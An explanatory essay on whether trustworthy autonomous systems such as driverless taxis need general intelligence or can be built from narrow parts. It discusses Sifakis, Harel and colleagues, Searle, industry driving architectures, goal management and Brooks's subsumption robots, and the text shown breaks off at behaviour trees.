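# Weak and strong AI: does trustworthy autonomy need general intelligence, or can it be built from narrow parts?

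## Weak, strong, narrow and general AI, and what trustworthy autonomy means

Engineers call an AI system weak, or narrow, when it does one task or a limited set of tasks, such as reading road signs or playing chess. Strong, or general, AI could learn and perform most of the cognitive tasks that people can, including unfamiliar ones. The difference matters for autonomous systems, which pursue a changing set of goals in a changing environment with little or no human help. Driverless taxis are the best-known example; others include delivery robots, self-managing power grids and automated factories. The people who build and study these systems disagree about whether there could be good reason to trust them if every part is narrow.

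In *Autonomics*, the computer scientists David Harel, Assaf Marron and Joseph Sifakis (2020) call for a new engineering foundation for "next-generation" autonomous systems, which they expect to become common only after many years. These systems will have to decide between conflicting goals, and the three remark in a footnote that such decisions, though complex, do not require "resolving all of the issues around general, human-level artificial intelligence". Their running example is a vehicle that carries goods around a factory yard. The owner of a chemical plant may want it to roll carefully past a stop sign when a delivery is very urgent, while the manufacturer, worried about liability, may have programmed it never to disobey one.

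They state this as a belief and give no argument for it there. A few months earlier, in the main text of the same paper's preprint, *Autonomics*, Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019) wrote more bluntly that strong AI is "not a prerequisite" for trustworthy autonomous systems. The later wording is a weaker claim, since a machine that does not need all of the issues resolved might still need most of them resolved.

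### How the authors' statements fit together

Other work by the same authors, however, seems to suggest that autonomy needs more than weak AI. *Autonomous Systems*, the slides for a keynote Sifakis gave in Milan (2019), credited next-generation systems with "broad intelligence" and described their handling of changing, possibly conflicting goals as part of a trend from weak to strong AI. Harel and colleagues made the same link in the closing discussion of the 2020 paper, and added that machines able to replace people in judging situations and adapting their decisions will need "some aspects of general AI". *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2022) argued that the challenges go well beyond the limits of weak AI.

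Most of this is consistent. Weak AI can be insufficient without strong AI being necessary if something lies between the two, and the proposed candidate is engineering. In *AI Today and Tomorrow*, an undated set of slides, Sifakis argues that weak AI already supplies the elements of an intelligent system, but that nobody has principles for assembling them like those engineers use for bridges and buildings. Sifakis and Harel also insist that some of the difficult problems have no direct connection with intelligence. They give the example of four vehicles that meet at a four-way stop. Each vehicle is safe by itself, but because each obeys the right-of-way rule and waits for the others, none ever moves. A tie-breaking rule would resolve the deadlock without making any of them more intelligent.

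Harel and colleagues also change their definition of strong AI. In the 2019 preprint, they use the term for general methods of deciding between complex combinations of goals, in contrast with solving specific problems. In the 2020 footnote, they use it for human-level intelligence in all areas. A factory vehicle might have a sound general method for ranking its goals and still be unable to follow a joke or fill in a tax return.

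One part of the 2022 paper does not fit this reading. Sifakis and Harel propose to judge machines by a "replacement game", in which a machine takes a person's place in a large organisation and passes if a human tester cannot detect the change. They add that machines would need extremely rich symbolic knowledge to understand situations as well as people do, and that building systems that acquire it is probably the hardest problem of all. An autonomous car that had to meet this standard on any road, in any weather, would come close to needing general intelligence. But Sifakis and Harel stop short of demanding this, and advise engineers to limit their ambitions for total autonomy and divide the work between people and machines.

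These statements allow the conditional position that narrow parts, properly assembled, may be enough for a bounded job when people are ready to step in. No worked-out argument supports the 2020 belief for an unbounded job. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) calls autonomous systems the ultimate stage in the development of AI and the kind that most closely resembles human intelligence, and he still proposes to build them from separate modules around a shared memory.

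### Searle's distinction and the engineers'

Some of the confusion over terms goes back to 1980, when the philosopher John Searle introduced the phrases weak AI and strong AI in his paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He had a different contrast in mind. Weak AI in his sense is the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, because programs can simulate mental processes. Strong AI is the claim that a suitably programmed computer would actually have a mind and literally understand things. Searle objected only to strong AI. To argue against it, he imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. The person's answers satisfy the Chinese speakers outside, but the person understands none of them.

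Searle's distinction between weak and strong AI does not depend on how many kinds of task a system can do. A chess program that really understood chess would have a mind in Searle's sense, though an engineer would still call it narrow AI. An engineer would call a machine general AI if it could do every human job, even if it had no inner life and Searle would deny that it understood anything.

Only the engineers' distinction, between narrow and general AI, bears on whether to trust an autonomous machine. Whether a car stops for a child on a crossing depends heavily on the range of situations it can handle, but not on whether it understands what a child is or merely computes as though it did. Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, similarly argues that others recognise an entity as autonomous by how it behaves towards them, so designers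 need not assume anything about consciousness.

Sifakis's 2026 paper criticises current studies for judging qualities such as responsibility by behaviour alone. He holds that an agent with these qualities must act intentionally, understand the norms that govern it, answer for its actions and bear the consequences. People meet these conditions and present AI systems do not. This view is close to Searle's. But a manufacturer or operator can answer for a driverless taxi in court, as companies already do for lifts and aircraft. The requirement relevant to safety is that the machine use its knowledge of the norms when it selects an action. Whether it does so depends on its design, which can be inspected at least in principle.

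Yamada also uses a second weak–strong pair, which is easy to confuse with the first. A system has weak autonomy if it chooses the means to goals that someone else has set, and strong autonomy if it sets its own goals and values, like Kant's moral agent, who legislates for himself. A taxi that picked its own destinations would be strongly autonomous. When engineers speak of full autonomy for a car, they usually mean weak autonomy without human help.

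### What counts as general

The engineers' term is also imprecise. "An ability to learn and perform most of the cognitive tasks that people can, including unfamiliar ones" is about as good a definition as any in current use, but it does not specify how many tasks count as "most", or whether "people" means ordinary adults or experts. It also does not separate performing tasks from learning them, and a system with many trained skills may be poor at learning a new one on the job. People may also apply it by averaging performance across tasks, although a system can outperform specialists in many subjects and still fail at something a child finds easy. For a passenger, that single failure may matter more than the average.

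The replacement game of Sifakis and Harel is more concrete, but it measures fitness for a particular job, so a sorting machine could pass it in a sorting office. Science and Technology Daily (2025), a Chinese newspaper, reported that Sifakis regards artificial general intelligence as more of a buzzword coined by technology companies. The term's vagueness is less of a problem here than it might be, because one can ask which abilities a job requires, and whether a specialised part can supply each of them, without first settling where general intelligence begins.

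### Solving a problem and deciding which problem to solve

In narrow problem-solving, someone else supplies the goal and the machine finds a way to reach it. Sifakis's 2019 keynote describes this using a graph whose nodes are the possible states of the world and whose edges are actions. The machine controls some of the actions, and the environment (other drivers, pedestrians, the weather) controls the rest. Some states are marked "Bad" and others "Target". A plan is a tree that fixes the machine's action at each of its turns and branches on everything the environment might do in reply. It succeeds if no branch enters a Bad state and every branch eventually reaches a Target. Procedures can compute such plans from the graph and the goals, but on an infinite graph they may run forever without producing an answer.

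Chess fits this description well, with the opponent's moves as the uncontrollable actions, and so does much of driving. Sifakis distinguishes invariant goals, such as never colliding, which must always hold, from transient goals, such as completing a parking manoeuvre, which the car can drop once it has achieved them.

All of this assumes that somebody has already marked the states. General decision-making starts earlier, because the machine has to work out which goals apply in the present situation, which should give way when it cannot meet them all, and when to revise the list of goals. In the stop sign case, a planner can correctly compute both a route that waits and one that does not, but the graph does not determine whether the urgent delivery outranks the law. Better forecasting does not settle this either because, as Sifakis points out, a model of the world can predict what might happen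 but cannot determine what the machine should do.

In practice the two activities overlap. Sifakis and Harel describe goal management, one of the five functions that make up autonomous behaviour in their account, as selecting a compatible subset from a set of pre-defined goals. If the designers have specified both the goals and their priorities in advance, a narrow machine can compute the choice. Sifakis and Harel also observe that people do not limit themselves to a predefined number of goals. The case for general intelligence is therefore strongest when the designers' list turns out to be wrong or incomplete and has to be revised.

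### Competence, breadth and autonomy

Four familiar machines show that a machine can need less supervision than another without being more intelligent, and can be more intelligent without being able to do more things.

| System | Competence | Breadth | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Near perfect at its task | One quantity in one room | None in the engineers' sense |
| Chess engine | Better than any human player | One game | Selects its own moves, in a closed world with fixed rules |
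| Chatbot | Uneven, expert in places and wrong in others | Very wide | Low while each reply waits for a person's prompt |
| Driverless taxi | Good within its service area | One job | High, with no driver on board |

Sifakis defines autonomy as the capacity to achieve a set of coordinated goals by one's own means, without human intervention, while adapting to changes in the environment. Running without supervision is evidently not enough. A thermostat may run for years without anyone touching it, but Sifakis and Harel class it as automation because it receives a number and applies a fixed rule. In the keynote, Sifakis compares it with a train shuttle, a chess-playing robot, a football-playing robot and a driverless car. The chess robot plans as it goes and draws on stored knowledge. The football robot and the car must also generate knowledge from a scene that keeps moving.

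The difference between breadth and autonomy is clearest in the chatbot and the taxi. The chatbot can discuss tax law, poetry and road safety, but in its plain form it does nothing until somebody types. If a developer lets the same language model run programs and work unattended for hours, it becomes much more autonomous but no broader. Definitions differ on which systems count as autonomous. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) requires only that a system can take actions with little or no human supervision, and its examples range from chatbots and vacuum cleaners to self-driving vehicles. Sifakis and Harel distinguish autonomous systems from personal assistants and game-playing robots. Sifakis's definition also excludes human intervention, whereas the 2020 paper permits a little, so a taxi with a help desk could count as autonomous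 only under the latter.

Sifakis separates an agent's competence from its authority, using the example of a police car, which needs the same driving abilities as any other car but also has the authority to stop vehicles. Similarly, if a regulator withdraws a taxi operator's permit, the taxi loses its autonomy even though it can still drive as well as before.

Breadth and autonomy are somewhat related. In Sifakis's view, an agent's autonomy grows with the richness of its goals, so a car that can overtake and cross busy intersections has far more autonomy than one that can only keep its lane. But this is breadth within a single job, which is much narrower than competence at most of the things people do.

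### Trustworthiness and the operating domain

Sifakis and Harel call a system trustworthy if it behaves as expected despite design errors, hardware failures, misuse, attacks and unpredictable events. Chance and colleagues say trustworthiness results from objective assessment against appropriate standards, and they distinguish it from the trust users feel. They sort the qualities to assess into eight categories, including reliability, robustness, security and ethics, and note that standards for adaptability, cooperation and fairness still need attention. Together, the two accounts suggest that a system is trustworthy when evidence justifies confidence that it will behave acceptably when things go wrong.

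Before anyone can test whether a system behaves "as expected", someone has to decide what to expect, which is harder than it looks. Harel and colleagues mention a valet-parking robot, which is simpler than a driverless car. Even so, customers could fairly ask whether it would notice a child left on the back seat or a dog lying under the vehicle, and what it would do next.

The evidence is no easier to obtain. Sifakis puts the failure rate that safety-critical tasks demand at around 10⁻⁸ per hour of operation, or one failure in 100 million hours, and says that AI components cannot at present achieve it. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles running day and night would take more than eleven years to accumulate that many hours, so road testing alone could hardly prove that a system meets the requirement. Not every task requires such a low failure rate. In the 2019 keynote, Sifakis weighs a system's trustworthiness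 against the criticality of the task, meaning how severe the consequences of an error would be. A misplaced advertisement does little harm, while a mistake in brain surgery may kill. He also notes that people accept human error more readily than machine failure, which further raises the standard for any machine that takes over a person's work.

A claim that a system is trustworthy means little until someone specifies where and when the system is supposed to work. A system's operating domain, which engineers call its "operational design domain", is the set of places, weather, speeds and other conditions it was designed for. The usual scale of driving automation, from the engineering body SAE International, runs from level 0 to level 5 and takes this domain into account. A level 4 car drives itself only in limited areas or under special circumstances, while a level 5 car drives itself without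 restriction. Sifakis and Harel see a significant gap between these two levels. A geofenced area, which has a digital boundary the car may not cross, is more predictable and has far fewer possible interactions, and its operators can install extra instruments to help the car perceive its surroundings.

Designers make narrow competence sufficient mainly by restricting the domain, but the restriction can't exclude every unexpected event. A self-driving car geofenced to one district may still encounter a burst water main, a fallen mattress or a police officer with unusual instructions.

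### Where general intelligence might enter a system

General intelligence, artificial or human, could enter an autonomous system through its training, one of its components, its final decisions, or the people who back it up. Whether autonomy needs general intelligence may depend on which route we consider.

During training, developers might use a broadly capable model to label sensor recordings, invent traffic scenes for a simulator or teach a smaller network. The finished vehicle would carry only the smaller network. The vehicle would therefore be narrow in use even though a broader model had helped to make it, just as human engineers have always used their general intelligence to build machines that have none.

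A broad model might serve as one component of a driverless car, interpreting a police officer's spoken instructions, which Harel and colleagues list among the hard cases for such cars. It would pass its interpretation to conventional software that still controls the steering and brakes. Engineers could test the component separately and limit the effects of a misinterpretation.

Letting a general system make the final decisions is a much larger step. The system would decide which goal gives way when goals conflict, and its choice would directly control the vehicle, so nobody could trust the vehicle without trusting the general intelligence inside it. The 2020 claim is that human-level AI is unnecessary, above all for the decisions that next-generation systems face.

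An autonomous system may still rely on people for help. Harel and colleagues include consulting humans or other systems among the ways to deal with conflicting goals. They also describe the factory vehicle sending a picture of an object it cannot recognise to a remote server, which identifies the object or issues instructions. If a person is at the other end of such a link, the vehicle is relying on human general intelligence from outside. This kind of help takes time, and Sifakis and Harel warn that anyone whom an autopilot asks to intervene must have the information and the time to understand the situation and act. A taxi stopped at the kerb can wait a minute for a remote helper, but one closing on an obstacle at 60 kilometres an hour has to rely on what is already in the car.

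## How an autonomous system is assembled from specialised parts

Whether a driverless car can be built from narrow parts depends on what each part has to do. Harel and colleagues divide the work into five functions. Perception and model update establish what is happening around the car. Goal management and planning determine what it should do. Self-adaptation adjusts the goals and the decision process over time.

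### The five functions

Perception turns raw signals, such as camera images, radar echoes and laser measurements from lidar, into a list of objects with their positions and speeds. Neural networks do this job, and Sifakis and Harel consider them the best technology for it. They do not solve what Sifakis calls the framing problem, in which the system must pick out the facts that matter for its present goals, although nobody can list in advance all the facts that don't. In his design, perception also tests whether each finding is plausible, and if it is not, corrects it, discards it or raises an alarm. This test may reject something unlikely but real. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, include an aeroplane on the road among the rare scenes found by a search tool at Mobileye, the driving-technology company where both work.

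Model update turns the list of objects into a running model of the surroundings, which holds each object's current state and how that state could change. If perception detects a lorry 30 metres ahead, stored knowledge can add how sharply a lorry of that type brakes, and a detailed map can add the junction hidden behind it. Trained networks then predict where everything is likely to move. Better sensors reduce the uncertainty but, as Sifakis and Harel point out, cannot remove all of it. For example, a camera cannot detect whether a driver intends to turn if the driver has not yet decided.

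Goal management uses this model to select compatible goals from the designers' list, usually with priorities and numerical optimisation. The computation is demanding because it must finish before the situation changes.

Planning converts the selected goals into commands for the steering, brakes and motor. Control theory is enough for following a lane, while search procedures and trained networks propose longer manoeuvres. Sifakis calls prediction and planning the "Achilles' heel" of AI agents. He argues that a language model's plan ends up as a fixed sequence of steps, which suits booking a trip but not driving, where the plan must include a response to whatever other road users do. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for good results over many trials, can train a planner to reach its targets. But it improves the average result, which does not guarantee that a rule such as "never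 collide" will hold in situations the training did not cover.

In self-adaptation, a system uses its record of past perceptions, actions and mistakes to change its goals or how it chooses and pursues them. Harel and colleagues describe several degrees of this, and no single narrow technique covers them all. A machine might find its way round an unfamiliar obstacle by trial and error, or keep re-evaluating its whole history for as long as it operates. It might even revise its purpose. For example, a car that learns its user cannot travel could arrange to bring people to the user instead.

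The names of the functions have changed in later versions of the architecture.

| 2020 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Perception | Perception module |
| Model update | Reflection | Situation awareness, in the reactive module |
| Goal management | Goal management | Decision making, in the reactive module |
| Planning | Planning | Decision making, in the reactive module |
| Self-adaptation | Knowledge management | Split between the proactive module and updates to the knowledge base |

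The first four functions changed mostly in how they were labelled and grouped, but the fifth changed in substance. In 2022 it became maintaining a store of knowledge, including new concepts and goals. In 2026 Sifakis added a proactive module that monitors the machine's condition. If a car's battery falls below 15 per cent, for instance, the module lists the remedies (recharge at one of two stations, or return to base), chooses one and passes it on as a goal.

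Conventional software can already do that. Learning is much harder, and Sifakis calls it the most challenging condition for the module to maintain. His example is a car that recognises its map is several years old and sets itself the goal of updating it. But a designer could easily anticipate that maps go out of date and write a rule for it, so the example does not show how a machine would notice a gap nobody had anticipated.

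### One decision cycle at a red light

Sifakis illustrates the architecture with a car that detects a red light and a child on the crossing. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and the stop line is 40 metres away. Sifakis and Harel suggest a cycle of about a tenth of a second for safe driving, and in that time the car covers 1.4 of the 40 metres.

The cycle begins with perception, which identifies a red light, a child and a car in front from the camera, radar and lidar data. It estimates the distance to each and checks that they make sense together, for example whether there is a junction here and whether a pedestrian could be in that position. The model then places them on the map and adds what could happen next. The child might keep walking, stop or turn back.

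In theory, the system now builds the full tree of its own actions and the environment's possible responses, but this tree grows very quickly. If the car considers just three actions per cycle and the child has three possible responses, the number of branches grows ninefold each cycle and reaches about 3.5 billion after one second of driving. A practical planner must therefore either look only a short way ahead or examine a small selection of trajectories.

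Goal management keeps the goals of avoiding a collision and stopping before the line, and postpones progress towards the destination. The traffic rules exclude running the light, and driving on to the pavement is also ruled out. Planning calculates that firm but comfortable braking, at a steady 2.4 metres per second squared, will stop the car at the line. If two possible commands conflict, such as braking abruptly and steering gently, the system applies a stored ranking that puts safety before comfort. It then sends the first brake command and starts again with fresh sensor data.

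At that deceleration the car needs nearly six seconds to stop, or about 58 cycles, and it can revise the plan in any of them if the child does something new. If perception identified the light and the child one second later, the car would have 26 metres left and need to brake at 3.7 metres per second squared. A two-second delay would leave 12 metres and require almost 8 metres per second squared, close to the limit for ordinary tyres on a dry road.

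No step in this cycle requires general intelligence, but the case is easy because the law, the child's safety and the passenger's interests all favour stopping. It would be much harder if a police officer were waving the car through the red light while the child hesitated at the kerb.

### Control at three time scales

Sifakis and Harel sort goals by how quickly the machine must act on them. Braking for the child is a short-term goal, as are keeping a safe distance and following a set path. Engineers can write these goals as equations and apply well-established control theory. Long-term goals, such as finishing the trip or saving fuel, are less strict. A half-hour trip contains 18,000 cycles, and a poor choice of route may delay the passenger by only a few minutes.

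Medium-term goals are manoeuvres such as overtaking or crossing a junction, and Sifakis and Harel consider them the hardest. They carry the same safety requirements as short-term goals, but their success depends on what other people do over several seconds. A car overtaking on a two-lane road has to judge whether the vehicle in front will speed up and whether the gap in the oncoming traffic will last. It cannot predict either from the laws of motion alone, and it has no time to consult anyone. Halfway through, it may be unable either to finish or to drop back safely. Smart grids have similar medium-term goals, since they must reconfigure themselves as demand and renewable supply change, without losing stability.

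The obvious arrangement is a hierarchy, with one level of control for each kind of goal. Each level would have its own map, from the road network at the top, through lanes and junctions, to a live picture of the immediate surroundings at the bottom. Engineers could then prove separately that the collision-avoidance level or the overtaking procedure works. The US standards institute NIST proposed such a design, called 4D/RCS, but Sifakis and Harel know of no full application beyond modest demonstrations. The main difficulty is coordinating the levels. If overtaking requires the car to accelerate, the lowest level must still be able to keep it on its path, and a change of goal at any level must be compatible with what the other levels are already doing.

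### Modular and end-to-end designs

The architecture described so far is modular, meaning that its stages are separate and engineers decide what passes between them. In an end-to-end design, one network maps sensor data directly to driving actions, and training adjusts the whole network at once.

The modular design is easier to test. If a car hits a traffic cone, engineers can check whether perception failed to detect the cone or planning failed to account for it. Sifakis and Harel also propose "relative verification", in which engineers assume that the trained parts are correct and, on that basis, prove that the conventional parts are too. This is a large assumption, since a trained part is correct only with some probability. Engineers must also show that parts which work separately behave correctly together.

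Testers of a purely end-to-end network mainly have its final trajectory to judge. *WOD-E2E* (2025), a set of unusual driving scenes released by the driverless-taxi company Waymo, scores a trajectory by how closely it matches the ones that human raters preferred. Earlier measures used the distance from the recorded path, which penalised a car for taking a different but equally safe one. The new score is fairer, but testers still cannot tell from a low score whether the network failed to detect something or detected it and responded badly.

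The scenes are also recordings, so the other vehicles do not react to the car under test. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) likens this kind of test to stepping into a video replay and argues for simulations in which other traffic responds to the car.

Modular designs lose information when one stage passes its output to the next. If perception passes on only "child, 38 metres, walking", the planner cannot account for a ball that has just rolled into the road. An end-to-end network can use any detail in the image, if it learned to do so in training. Developers can limit the loss in modular designs by having the stages exchange embeddings, long lists of numbers that encode what a network has detected. Embeddings retain much more information than a short list of objects, but engineers can't read them directly.

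The designs also differ in the data they need. Engineers can train a modular system's perception on images with the pedestrians marked. An end-to-end network learns from driving records, which give much weaker guidance because they show one action where several might have been acceptable, and many details of the scene did not affect that action. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua warn that such a network may learn shortcuts, such as deciding whether to stop by copying the surrounding drivers. It could then do well in traffic but fail to stop at a red light on an empty road.

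In a companion article, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua estimate how much data a network needs to learn rare scenes. Suppose that a rare scene makes up a fraction *p* of the *T* training examples the network sees. The useful signal about that scene grows in proportion to *pT*. Meanwhile, common scenes with more than one right answer push the network's settings back and forth at random. This noise accumulates like a random walk, to a size of about √(*T*/*d*), where *d* is the number of dimensions in the input. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore about *p*√(*Td*), and the network learns the rare scene reliably only when *T* reaches roughly 1/(*dp*²). A scene that is ten times rarer needs a hundred times as many examples. For a distribution with a great many rare scenes, they find that error falls so slowly that cutting it a hundredfold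 takes about 10²⁰ times as much data.

That number is not a forecast for real cars. The derivation uses a very small network and artificial data in which nine out of ten examples have a randomly chosen label, and its authors work for a company that sells a modular alternative. They also accept that end-to-end learning may work. Their list of remedies includes searching recordings for rare events, simulating more of them and giving the network additional tasks such as tracking objects, all of which an end-to-end developer could also do. A separate planner that learns by imitating human drivers would have the same trouble with scenes that allow several right answers. The argument is a strong objection to simply collecting more miles, but a weaker one to end-to-end designs.

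### How companies build their driving systems now

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system between the two designs. Two parts of Waymo's model interpret the scene. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data and quickly produces objects and embeddings. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, interprets unusual scenes more slowly. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the vision-language model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route, even if the lanes are physically clear. A third part, the world decoder, uses the outputs of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories for the car.

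During training, corrections pass through all the parts, as in an end-to-end network. But Waymo also has the model output objects, attributes and road layouts in a readable form, so that other software can check them. The full model is too large to run in a vehicle, so Waymo uses it to train a smaller one with the same structure.

Speed is one reason for this design. Waymo reports that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness on their own. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov gives the example of an object appearing from behind a parked car, where "milliseconds really matter".

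A separate validation layer checks each trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it. Waymo calls this layer independent, but also says it is based on AI and uses reinforcement learning, so it may not be simple enough for engineers to verify completely.

Mobileye keeps its stages more separate. Its *Compound AI* (2025) describes individual models for sensing, planning and acting, which engineers develop and refine independently. Some parts do not learn, including the core safety rules that the company calls RSS. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes two channels, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar, each of which builds a full model of the surroundings by itself. Mobileye has also shown investors a design in which one system predicts where the lane is, a second checks the prediction, and a third supplies an alternative if the check fails.

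Like Waymo, Mobileye uses a slow vision-language model for complex scenes. The model gives the planner structured advice but does not control the car or produce trajectories. If it misreads a scene, the planner could still make a worse decision, but the error could affect braking only through the fast system and its safety rules.

Public accounts of Nvidia and Tesla suggest that their designs are closer to end-to-end, though this evidence is weaker because it comes from journalists and commentators. Enderle (2026) reports in *CES 2026*, a trade column, that Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang unveiled Alpamayo, a model that connects vision and language to driving actions, and emphasises that such a car can explain its actions to passengers. A spoken explanation does not replace a separate stage that engineers can test, because the network might produce a sensible reason that played no part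 in its decision. Sifakis (2023) had already argued in *AI*, a set of conference slides, that a textual description of a network's behaviour is too weak to guarantee safety.

Understanding AI likens the systems that Tesla and the British company Wayve describe to Waymo's work with fine-tuned language models. It notes that the model in Waymo's current cars is a hybrid because it also contains the sensor fusion encoder. The comparison covers only the main networks, so it doesn't show what other software Tesla uses to check their output.

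### Is the field moving from end-to-end to modular designs?

Sifakis wrote in 2026 that the autonomous vehicle industry adopted monolithic end-to-end solutions very early, and that developers are gradually abandoning them for modular architectures. In 2022, he and Harel named Waymo and Nvidia as developers of solutions based solely on machine learning.

Waymo, by contrast, has moved to fewer, larger models. It says the industry began with many specialised modules, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for noticing when a light turns green, but that this "modular spaghetti" became impossible to maintain at scale. Waymo still rejects a pure end-to-end design because, it says, it is hard to understand how such a system reaches its decisions.

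Other companies are not clearly moving towards modules either. Mobileye presents its modular system as an alternative to the single end-to-end model that it says many developers still rely on. GM's *Compound AI* (2026) treats modular pipelines and pure end-to-end learning as two options and favours an architecture that blends learning from data with safety and interpretability. Kannan (2026), who leads autonomy technology at the driverless-car company Motional, writes that end-to-end training and related techniques show "immense promise".

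Sifakis is right that several leading developers reject a single network without checks. But developers have not all moved in the same direction. Waymo started with many modules and has been merging them, and it now combines joint training, readable intermediate results and a separate check. Sifakis also gives no count of systems to support a general trend, and a few companies' publications can't provide that count. Those publications also have a commercial purpose. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, described Waymo's account of its architecture as an attempt to build trust after deadly incidents involving pets.

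This middle ground differs somewhat from the design that Sifakis recommends. He and Harel want decisions to come from explicit models that engineers can analyse, with neural networks used mainly for perception. Mobileye's fixed safety rules partly follow this approach. In Waymo's cars, a trained network also generates the trajectories, which the validation layer then checks against explicit limits.

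### What the parts can do so far

Waymo reports that its cars have travelled more than 200 million miles without a human driver. This suggests that specialised components can perceive, model and plan well enough to do one job in selected cities, although Waymo uses a broadly trained model for the most unusual scenes. Sifakis's assessment of planning seems too harsh for this job, at least when a separate layer checks the plans.

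Goal management is harder to judge because Waymo's two accounts describe no separate stage for it. The priorities seem to be spread across the rewards used in training, the trajectories the network has learned to favour, and the limits the validation layer enforces. The car does balance progress against safety and comfort, but engineers cannot test this function separately, as they could under the five-function scheme.

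Self-adaptation is the weakest of the five. A car can respond to a new situation with the skills it already has. For example, Waymo's cars treat the stored map as one of several sources of information, so they can handle a detour or a temporary stop sign that is missing from the map. This is only the mildest form of adaptation that Harel and colleagues describe, because the car's goals and its way of making decisions stay the same.

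The learning takes place at Waymo, where a program called the Critic searches driving records for poor behaviour. Waymo then generates better alternatives, trains the driving model on them, and tests the result in simulation. It releases the new version only after its safety process, which includes expert human judgment, finds no unreasonable risk.

Mobileye automates more of the diagnosis with Meteor, the tool that found the aeroplane. Meteor uses a vision-language model to propose why a network failed. In one case, the proposed cause was that the network missed pedestrians whose legs or head were hidden, such as behind the bonnet of a car. Meteor then searches millions of hours of recordings for similar scenes, generates artificial ones where real examples are scarce, and accepts the explanation only if the network does clearly worse on these scenes than on average. The new examples are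 added to the training data.

Both methods can improve a whole fleet, but they do not make a single car adaptive. A car that handles an unfamiliar barrier badly in the morning will have the same software when it meets the barrier again in the afternoon. A good reason to accept this is that if each car rewrote its own decision process on the road, earlier test results would no longer describe the car that carries the passengers. Sifakis and Harel raise a similar concern about over-the-air updates to safety-critical software, but a manufacturer can at least test an update before sending it.

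## How a machine without general intelligence chooses between conflicting goals

A car that has to be safe, legal, prompt and comfortable regularly can't be all four at once. Goal management decides which goal gives way, and of the five functions it is the one people most readily associate with judgement. Engineers have written software for it for about forty years without using general intelligence. Their methods differ mainly in where the designer puts the priorities, which may be in the wiring between programs, the order of branches in a tree, a set of numerical weights or a ranked list.

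### Goals that must always hold and goals that end

Sifakis distinguishes invariant goals, which must always hold, from transient goals, which a machine can drop once it has achieved them. This distinction matters here because the two kinds fail in different ways. Sifakis and Harel similarly separate negative goals, which concern states to avoid, from positive goals, which concern states to reach.

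A machine needs both kinds of goal. A self-driving taxi could avoid hitting anyone by staying in the garage, but then it would carry no passengers. Driving to a destination involves some risk, and many conflicts between goals come from this. Invariant goals can also conflict with each other, for example when the car can only give a cyclist enough room by driving over a solid line.

An investigator can read from a car's records exactly when it broke an invariant goal. The records can't show when it failed a transient goal without a deadline, because the car might still achieve that goal later. A car stopped behind a broken-down lorry, for example, has broken no rule and might still reach its destination. Unless the designer sets a deadline or a penalty for delay, nothing in the car's goals makes it stop waiting.

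Sifakis also distinguishes physical constraints from norms. A concrete barrier stops a car regardless of its software, but the car can illegally run a red light. Because a machine can break a norm, and may benefit from breaking it, it needs what he calls a value system, which scores the possible outcomes. For a car, he suggests that safety might come first, with comfort and efficiency weighted to suit the passengers. This combines a strict ranking with a set of weights, and each has different weaknesses.

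### Layered reflexes

*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes a robot that pursues several goals with no central decision-maker. Brooks gives the example of a robot that inspects railway tracks. Normally it should continue to the next tie, but when a train is coming, getting off the track matters far more, and the robot must still keep its balance while doing so.

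Most robots of the time processed information in a fixed sequence, from sensing through modelling and planning to action. Brooks instead built one complete behaviour, tested it thoroughly, and then added others on top. The first behaviour, Level 0, keeps the robot away from objects. The software treats every point that the sonar detects as pushing the robot away with a force that weakens with the square of the distance. It adds up these forces and moves the robot if the total is large enough. A separate program halts the robot if something is directly ahead. Level 1 makes the robot wander by generating a new heading every ten seconds or so. Level 2 looks for a corridor of free space and sends the robot along it.

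Each level consists of small programs that send messages to each other along fixed connections, which Brooks calls wires. A higher level takes control by suppression, replacing the message that would normally reach a lower program with its own for a set time. For instance, when level 1 has a heading, it combines it with the push from nearby obstacles and sends the result in place of level 0's command. If the higher level sends nothing in time, the lower one carries on. Brooks calls this a subsumption architecture because the higher levels subsume the roles of the lower ones.

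Brooks gave avoiding walls priority over exploring when he connected the wires, so the robot never computes which is more important. The robot wandered around a laboratory and a machine room for a few hours, and it hit nothing under level 0 control, although Brooks admits that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow.

The robot sometimes got stuck when a sonar error put its target behind a wall, because the pull of the target and the push of the wall cancelled out. Another program checked whether the robot had been idle for a few seconds and, if so, started a search for a different corridor. This remedy needed no understanding of walls, but it worked only because the design included a check for idleness.

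*On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) reports that the most ambitious subsumption robot, Herbert, could find and retrieve soda cans in an office, but that there is no record of it ever doing so flawlessly. It quotes Hartley's finding that upper layers interfered with the inner workings of lower ones, so a small change at the bottom could force engineers to redesign the whole controller. Hartley also found that a low level should sometimes override a higher one, which is a serious objection when a goal's importance depends on the circumstances, as it does for the robot on the railway track.

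Several groups then independently arrived at designs with three layers. A fast controller runs simple behaviours such as following a wall, a sequencer selects which behaviour to run, and a planner does the slow calculations. Gat recommends that the controller's routines reliably detect when they have failed, since no one can write routines that never fail on a real robot. The sequencer can then try something else.

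### Behaviour trees

A behaviour tree is one way to specify what a sequencer should try, and in what order. According to *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2020), the method came to robotics from computer games. Roboticists still use it, for example to coordinate movement and object handling in *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026).

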